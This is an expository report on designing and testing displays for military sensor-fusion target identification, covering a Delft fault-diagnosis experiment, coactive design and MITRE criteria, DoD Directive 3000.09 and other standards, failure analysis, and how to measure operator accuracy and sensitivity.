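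People may need different displays for noticing that something is wrong and for finding its cause. In Burns's process control experiment, people detected sensor failures fastest with a display that integrated the data very little, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) describe this result in *Ecological interface design* and report their own experiment at Delft University of Technology, which tested whether explicit links between two levels of information help people find a faulty source.

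Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated air traffic. The main screen showed aircraft positions from radar. When a participant selected an aircraft, a circular diagram opened around it. Triangular zones in the diagram marked the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to others. The software calculated these zones from positions the aircraft themselves broadcast.

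In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. This put its zone in the wrong place, which left a gap that looked safe and made three of the four pieces of automated advice in the run wrong. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice before the software carried it out.

All participants could look for the fault by checking whether every zone matched an aircraft on the radar. Half of them also had explicit links. Hovering over an aircraft highlighted its zone, and clicking a zone highlighted its aircraft.

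In complex traffic, participants with the links were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with it (p = 0.046), but the difference was not significant in simple traffic. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bijsterbosch, 2015), a thesis on the same experiment, reports a significant benefit in both. In the thesis, participants had to find the right aircraft, while in the later article they also had to explain the fault, which may be why the results differ. According to the thesis, participants without the links could also tell that something was wrong, but were worse at finding the aircraft responsible.

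Better diagnosis did not lead to significantly better decisions about the advice. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, but not always because they believed it. Participants could control an aircraft manually only after it had received advice, and ten of the sixteen answered the advice mainly to gain control. Either answer would have given them control, but the "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which Borst and colleagues think may have encouraged acceptance.

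In simple traffic with a fault, participants who had the links also took significantly longer to respond and inspected the diagrams of more aircraft. They used the links to look for other solutions and work around the automation, whereas Borst and colleagues had expected the links to make the search more efficient. Operators who understand more of a situation may therefore disagree with the software more often, including when it is right.

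Participants hovered much more often than they clicked, and Bijsterbosch reports that three of the eight with links never clicked on a zone. If they were inspecting one aircraft when advice arrived for another, they needed an extra click before the function would work for the new aircraft, and Bijsterbosch thinks this may have discouraged them. Clicking on a zone was the quickest way to start the search, but only three people discovered this method. Two of them were among the few who rejected nearly all the wrong advice. Two people are weak evidence, but their success suggests that operators need training in how to search a display as well as in what it contains.

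The experiment modestly supports linking a result to the data behind it. The groups were small, and the researchers compared them on many measures, so one result with a p-value just below 0.05 could be due to chance. Participants also knew that position errors might occur and had seen two in training, whereas an operator who expects no fault may not look for one. Most importantly, both groups had the radar positions and the zones, so the experiment tested how a display should connect two sources, not whether people decide better when they can see both.

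### A display for one track

A designer can combine these arrangements, as in the following sketch. The map shows only fused identities, with a small mark on any track whose sensors conflict. Selecting a track opens a panel at the side of the screen, away from other tracks' data. The panel puts each sensor's opinion beside the overall one, as Couch and Miller's cockpit design does. Each row has a three-part bar showing belief, disbelief and uncertainty about whether the track is hostile. A line of text above the rows warns that the track came very close to another one 30 seconds ago.

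The values below are invented, and the fused result comes from the consensus operator.

| Source | Supports | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Age of data | Health | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused result | Hostile | (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) | – | 3 of 4 sensors reporting | All sensors |
| Engine signature | Enemy fighter | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 3 seconds | Working | Own radar |
| Emitter detection | Enemy fighter | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 50 seconds | Working | Own receiver |
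| Camera | Airliner | (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) | 2 seconds | Working | Own camera |
| IFF | Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | – | Offline | Own interrogator |

Suppose the rules of engagement require a belief of 0.70. An operator could work through the panel in this order:

1. The mark on the map shows that this track needs a closer look, so the operator selects it.
2. The top row shows that the identification only just meets the standard.
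3. The bars show that the camera is the dissenting sensor. Its reading is strong and two seconds old, so it is not a leftover from an earlier view.
4. The IFF row shows that the interrogator is offline. The aircraft has not failed to answer a query, because the system has not been able to send one.
5. The emitter reading is 50 seconds old, which makes it older than the close pass with the other track. It may describe the other aircraft.
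6. The operator removes the emitter reading, as a Horizon user could remove a doubtful report. Belief in "hostile" falls to 0.61, below the standard.

The operator can now take specific steps, such as asking a nearby ship to send an IFF query and listening again for the aircraft's radar. The panel does not prove the aircraft is an airliner, because the engine signature is also recent and still supports identifying it as an enemy fighter.

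With a few seconds left, the operator may have time to see only that the camera disagrees. The software could compare the age of the emitter reading with the time of the close pass and mark the reading as doubtful. It could also leave the reading out of the fusion until the receiver detects the aircraft again, and the top row would then already show a belief of 0.61.

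## How such displays are judged

Assessors can compare a design with published principles and official standards before anyone uses it. This takes little effort and catches obvious omissions, such as a reading with no time on it. But a panel that lists every sensor's output, age and origin may still not help anyone decide. Only a test with operators can show whether the display improves identification, and the result depends heavily on which cases the testers include and how they average them.

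### Observability, predictability and directability

Coactive design is a method for designing teams of people and machines, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues originally developed for robots. It concentrates on how the partners depend on each other. The interdependence analysis that an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis applied to air combat comes from this method. Coactive design has three criteria:

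- Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge.
- Predictability means that each partner behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability means that each partner can influence what the other does.

For a fusion display, the criteria are whether the operator can see what an identification is based on, anticipate how it will change, and do something about a doubtful reading.

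Suppose a camera loses sight of an aircraft behind a cloud. The display meets the first criterion if it shows that the camera's last reading is 20 seconds old. To make the system predictable, designers could have the software raise the reading's uncertainty at a steady rate, so the operator expects the fused result to drift. To make it directable, they could let the operator re-aim the camera, or remove its reading and recalculate.

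The argument for showing sensor outputs depends mostly on observability, which is not enough on its own. An operator who can see that a reading is stale, but cannot refresh it, remove it or delay the engagement, has little more real choice than the drone supervisors who had only one available action. Predictability may depend more on the fusion method than on the display. Because the consensus operator adds up evidence, human operators can learn roughly how a new report will change its result. That is much harder with a neural network that combines features, however many readings the screen shows.

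### The ten themes in MITRE's guide

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has published a longer list. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) draws general requirements from a survey of the research literature and groups them under ten themes. The table turns each theme into a question about a fusion display.

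| Theme | Question about a fusion display |
|---|---|
| Observability | Can the operator see which sensors support "hostile" and how the software combined them? |
| Predictability | Can the operator tell what will happen to the identification if the IFF interrogator goes offline? |
| Directing attention | Does the display point out a new conflict while there is still time to act on it? |
| Exploring the solution space | Can the operator compare "airliner" and "enemy fighter" as explanations of the same readings? |
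| Adaptability | Does the system still give a usable identification when an enemy jams one sensor? |
| Directability | Can the operator exclude a reading or send a sensor to look again? |
| Calibrated trust | Can the operator tell in which conditions such identifications are often wrong? |
| Common ground | Does the software know what the operator learned at the briefing, such as that an ally's transponders are failing? |
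| Information presentation | Can the operator recognize a conflict at a glance, without doing sums? |
| Design process | Did trained operators help to design the display and try it in realistic scenarios? |

The general requirements are deliberately broad, and McDermott and colleagues expect developers to tailor them. To do this, developers interview at least three to five experts for each role, in sessions of about 90 minutes, then sort the answers by theme and write requirements for their own system. One general requirement is to show when information was last updated. For combat identification, a developer might rewrite it as a requirement that a tester can check: "show the age of each sensor reading in seconds, and mark any reading taken before the track last came close to another".

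Interviews are a weaker guide to what operators will use. In US Navy research in the 1990s, officers asked for raw data but did not much like a panel that supplied some of it.

### Full visibility against low workload

Several of the guide's requirements support showing sensor outputs, and several others support showing only the fused result.

| Requirements that favour showing the sources | Requirements that favour showing the result |
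|---|---|
| Let users view information sources, so that they can judge how reliable each one is | Combine information from several sources into a coherent picture |
| Show how certain each source is | Present information that the system has already integrated and calculated |
| Show when information was last updated | Let users scan for anomalies without difficult mental work |
| Show intermediate results in an understandable form | Use as few windows and screens as possible |

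A display that shows the fused identity on the map and lets users view the individual sensor outputs meets nearly all of the requirements, at least on paper. But the requirement on sensor outputs is only that users can view them. A display that put them three menus deep would also pass, although nobody could open them during an engagement.

The guide's definition of observability leaves the same question open. A system is observable when it provides "the needed level of insight" into its sources and calculations, but supporters and opponents of fuller displays disagree about what level is needed.

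Other principles conflict too. The guide requires alerting the operator to abnormal behaviour and minimizing false alarms, so designers must still choose how much disagreement between sensors justifies an alert. It also requires software to adjust to the operator's workload and to behave as the operator expects in all circumstances. If the software closes the sensor panel whenever the operator is busy, an operator who does not know this may think the missing panel means the sensors agree.

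McDermott and colleagues describe the requirements as evidence-based, but they give little evidence for those about sources. They cite the same reference for letting users view sources and for showing each source's certainty, and none for the requirement about the time of the last update. A display that meets these requirements follows expert advice, but that does not show that it improves decisions.

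In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (2023), Morey, Walli and colleagues began work on a shorter checklist. Designers have long used usability heuristics, rules of thumb for spotting faults in an interface, but those rules treat the machine as a passive tool. Morey and colleagues wanted to add heuristics for machines that behave more like partners. They say forty years of research has had limited influence partly because its findings were not put into language that designers can use. McDermott and colleagues similarly complain that operational systems rarely follow the published guidance.

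From that research, Morey and colleagues drew up ten requirements for machines. They call the list partial and preliminary, a first step towards heuristics, so an assessor cannot yet treat it as a standard. But the idea of joint activity suggests a question that an ordinary usability check could miss. If the software changes a track from "neutral" to "hostile" while the operator is looking at another one, does it draw attention to the change and give the reason, as a competent colleague would?

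### What official texts require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two of its provisions bear on sensor outputs:

- Data sources must be, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".
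- The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give transparent feedback on the status of the system.

Neither provision requires a display to show each sensor's output. The "relevant personnel" could be engineers or investigators who read the records afterwards, and "system status" could mean whether the weapon is armed and working. A display with only a fused result, a clear status panel and a complete log could plausibly comply. A designer who wants to show the sensor outputs can cite the directive in support, but can't claim that it requires them.

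The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover identification software that just advises a pilot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends closing this gap by counting software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as itself a weapon system.

The directive requires senior officials to approve some weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they select only objects, not people, as targets. Much of air defence would be exempt from this approval, but the rules for interfaces still apply.

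The text is also under revision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June requiring an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline fell in early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and recommended tightening the definitions. Assessors therefore need to check which version applies to the system they are assessing.

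According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft Senate bill would make the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects essential fighting skills. The draft's rules on autonomous weapons and military AI faced an uncertain path through Congress. Operators who no longer practise reading radar or IFF data will gain little from a display that lets them drill down to it.

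Developers may not follow official guidance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials said the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

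MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human-engineering standard, is more detailed about displays. Revision H dates from 2020, and the standard becomes binding when a contract cites it. Its long-standing rule is that a display should contain enough information for the user's task, but only what the user needs to act or decide. Information should also be in directly usable form, so that users don't have to convert or calculate. Under these rules, a designer may show a sensor's output only if the operator needs it for the decision, and whether operators do need it is disputed.

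The nuclear industry has dealt with a closely related problem in power plants, where several instruments may measure the same quantity, such as the water level in a vessel. A computer compares the readings, rejects any that look faulty and displays one validated value. NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms (revision 3, 2020), includes guidance on letting operators see the individual readings behind such a value. The guidelines do not have the force of a regulation.

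This precedent supports keeping the sensor outputs available, but monitoring a plant differs from identifying a target. Three water-level gauges should all give the same number, so an operator can spot the faulty one directly. A radar, an IFF interrogator and a camera measure different things, so an operator has to interpret each reading before comparing it with the others. Plant operators also often have minutes to investigate, while an air-defence crew may have seconds.

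### Analysing failures before a test

None of these texts lists situations for a tester to try, but engineers can produce such a list with a failure mode and effects analysis. They write down how each part of a system could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For a team of people and AI, the list also has to include failures between them. The operator may accept a wrong answer from the software or reject a right one, or a correct warning may arrive too late to use.

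In a common version of failure mode and effects analysis, engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to set priorities. This can rank a rare but disastrous failure below less severe ones.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports share a source, and the operator approves an attack on an airliner | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
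| The operator opens the wrong track's panel and loses several seconds | 4 | 8 | 6 | 192 |

The lost seconds come out ahead of the airliner. Engineers can avoid this by reviewing every failure of the highest severity, whatever its product.

The detection rating also depends on an assumption about the operator. Showing the origin of each report would lower the airliner's rating from 9 to 4, and its product from 180 to 80, only if operators notice that two reports have the same origin and understand what that means. A test is needed to find out whether they do.

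### A test with operators

A useful test would compare at least three displays: the fused result alone, the sensor outputs alone, and both together. The sensor outputs alone would show how well people combine the readings themselves, as the two-screen control does in Foyle's benchmark. A fourth display, with a fused score that accounts for conflict but no sensor outputs, would separate the effect of a better score from the effect of seeing the readings. Testers should also record how often the software would have been right without an operator, since a person who brings accuracy below that level is not adding a safeguard.

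The participants should be trained operators working under realistic time limits with other tasks to do. Each should use every display, in a varying order and with different but equally difficult tracks. Testers should not tell operators whether their decisions were right until the test is over.

The tracks should include at least the following cases.

| Case | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
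| All sensors agree and are right | Radar, emitter detection and camera all support "enemy fighter" | Accept quickly |
| All agree and are wrong | The track swapped identities with another one | Notice the earlier crossing and look again |
| One contradicts the others and is right | The camera has a clear view of an airliner | Reject the identification |
| One contradicts the others and is wrong | The camera sees an airliner's outline in thick haze | Accept it in spite of the camera |
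| One reading is stale | An emitter detection dates from before a close pass | Disregard that reading |
| Two reports share a source | A ship and a command post repeat one observation | Count it once and look for another source |

The test needs to include cases where the dissenting sensor is wrong as well as cases where it is right. If it were always right, operators would soon learn to follow it, and the display with both levels would look much better than it is.

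Tests should include the case in which all the sensors agree and are wrong, even though sensor outputs cannot reveal the error. Such errors happen even to people with no fusion software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

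Ramos writes that "every input I had pointed in the same direction", but also suggests that AI that fused sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. It could have done so only by finding a contradiction outside those inputs, for example in data on the positions of friendly troops. The reports may not have been independent, because men who have heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. A test based on this case would show whether seeing a row of agreeing sensors makes operators more confident in a wrong identification than seeing only the fused result.

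### What to measure

The main measures are accuracy, time, workload and overrides. Testers should report accuracy for each case, and count attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft separately from failures to engage enemies. The share of decisions made before the deadline is more useful than the average decision time, because a few very late decisions can matter more than a small delay in every decision. Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate factors such as mental demand and time pressure.

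The number of overrides means little unless testers separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. An operator who rejects more wrong identifications may simply be rejecting more of everything. Sensitivity (d′) can distinguish the two if the tester treats a wrong fused result as the target that the operator has to detect:

d′ = z(share of wrong results rejected) − z(share of right results rejected)

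Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Suppose operators using one display reject 60 per cent of wrong results and 5 per cent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.90. With another display, they reject 80 per cent of wrong results but also 30 per cent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.37. Operators correctly override more results with the second display, but they are worse at telling wrong results from right ones.

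A log of what operators opened would help explain the results, but the F-16 simulator study of fused scores did not report one. If displaying both the fused score and the sensor outputs brings no benefit, researchers could use the log to tell whether operators ignored the sensor outputs or misread them.

### What an average conceals

Suppose that operators who see only the fused result are right 95 per cent of the time when the sensors agree and 60 per cent when they conflict. If conflicts make up 5 per cent of cases, overall accuracy is

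0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60 = 93.25 per cent

Overall accuracy can hide how often operators make mistakes when sensors conflict. If sensors conflicted in 500 of 10,000 identifications, and operators made 200 mistakes in those cases and 475 in the other 9,500, their overall accuracy would be about 93 per cent. That is close to the 95 per cent they would achieve when the sensors agreed, but the conflicts would account for 5 per cent of cases and about 30 per cent of mistakes.

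Suppose a new display raises accuracy in conflicts to 80 per cent and changes nothing else. It halves the mistakes in the cases it was meant for, but overall accuracy rises by only one percentage point, to 94.25 per cent.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference, a test of overall accuracy would need about 9,200 decisions with each display, while a comparison of the conflicts alone would need about 80. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, which is not quite true when the same operators make many of them.

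Operators who meet a conflict on every second track in a test will start looking for conflicts, as they would not in service. One way to keep conflicts rare and still collect enough of them is to use more operators. If 40 people each handle 40 tracks per display, and 5 per cent of the tracks contain a conflict, each person meets only two conflicts with each display, but the test collects 80 for each display. If those 80 were divided among four kinds of conflict, however, each kind would appear only 20 times, too few for a reliable comparison.

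Reporting accuracy only for cases where the sensors conflict would be misleading, because a display that shows the sensor outputs may also lead operators to doubt some identifications on which the sensors agree. If such a display raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent when the sensors conflict but lowered it from 95 to 94 per cent when they agree, whether it was better than a display without the outputs would depend on how common conflicts are.

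| Share of cases with a conflict | Fused result only | Fused result and sensor outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| 5% | 93.25% | 93.3% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 91.2% |

The two displays lead to the same number of mistakes when about 4.8 per cent of cases contain a conflict. The share might be lower on peacetime patrols, in which case the fuller display would cause slightly more mistakes than it prevented. It could be much higher against an enemy who jams and deceives sensors. A programme that tests only in quiet conditions could therefore reject the design that would work better in a war. The 2023 directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, so the result could change if one display led to more attacks on airliners.

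### Measures of fit

Accuracy tests show whether a display works but may not explain why. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph published by the US Army War College, proposes judging AI-enabled command systems by how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its operating environment. It names three kinds of fit, each of which suggests something to measure in a fusion display.

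Representational fit is whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand. To test this, an evaluator could freeze the screen and ask the operator to describe the evidence. The extra detail in the fuller display has failed at its most basic purpose if operators cannot tell whether three sensors agree, two disagree with the third, or a single report has been counted three times.

Inferential fit is how well a system helps people form plausible explanations and reason under uncertainty. In Pfaff's example, software flags an unusual formation of armoured vehicles. Soldiers suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, so they search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. When sensors conflict, a tester could ask the operator to name the likely causes and choose what to check next. An operator who suspects that two aircraft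 share one track should look at the track's history, while one who suspects a faulty transponder should query it again or ask a nearby ship to do so.

Pfaff's third measure, adaptive fit, is whether decisions improve over time through feedback. To assess this, a tester would follow the system for months. When an operator rejects an identification and later evidence shows who was right, the software, the training or both should change in response. Patriot would have scored badly even before the 2003 war, because the Army's test findings never reached operator training.

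Pfaff developed these measures of fit mainly for software that predicts enemy intentions or proposes plans, where there may be no correct answer to compare with. An identification does have a correct answer, so accuracy should remain the main test of a fusion display, while the measures help explain the result.

Pfaff's monograph recommends maintaining "cognitive resonance" between users and the machine's output. If testers measured this by how often operators and software agree, an operator who approved every fused result without looking would get a perfect score.

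Crew size can also affect the result. Pfaff cites a 2024 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that with AI, the fire-support staff of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken many more during the Iraq War. In a full crew, one person can study the sensor outputs while another watches the other tracks. A display that works for that crew may not work for the smaller one that the software was meant to make possible.
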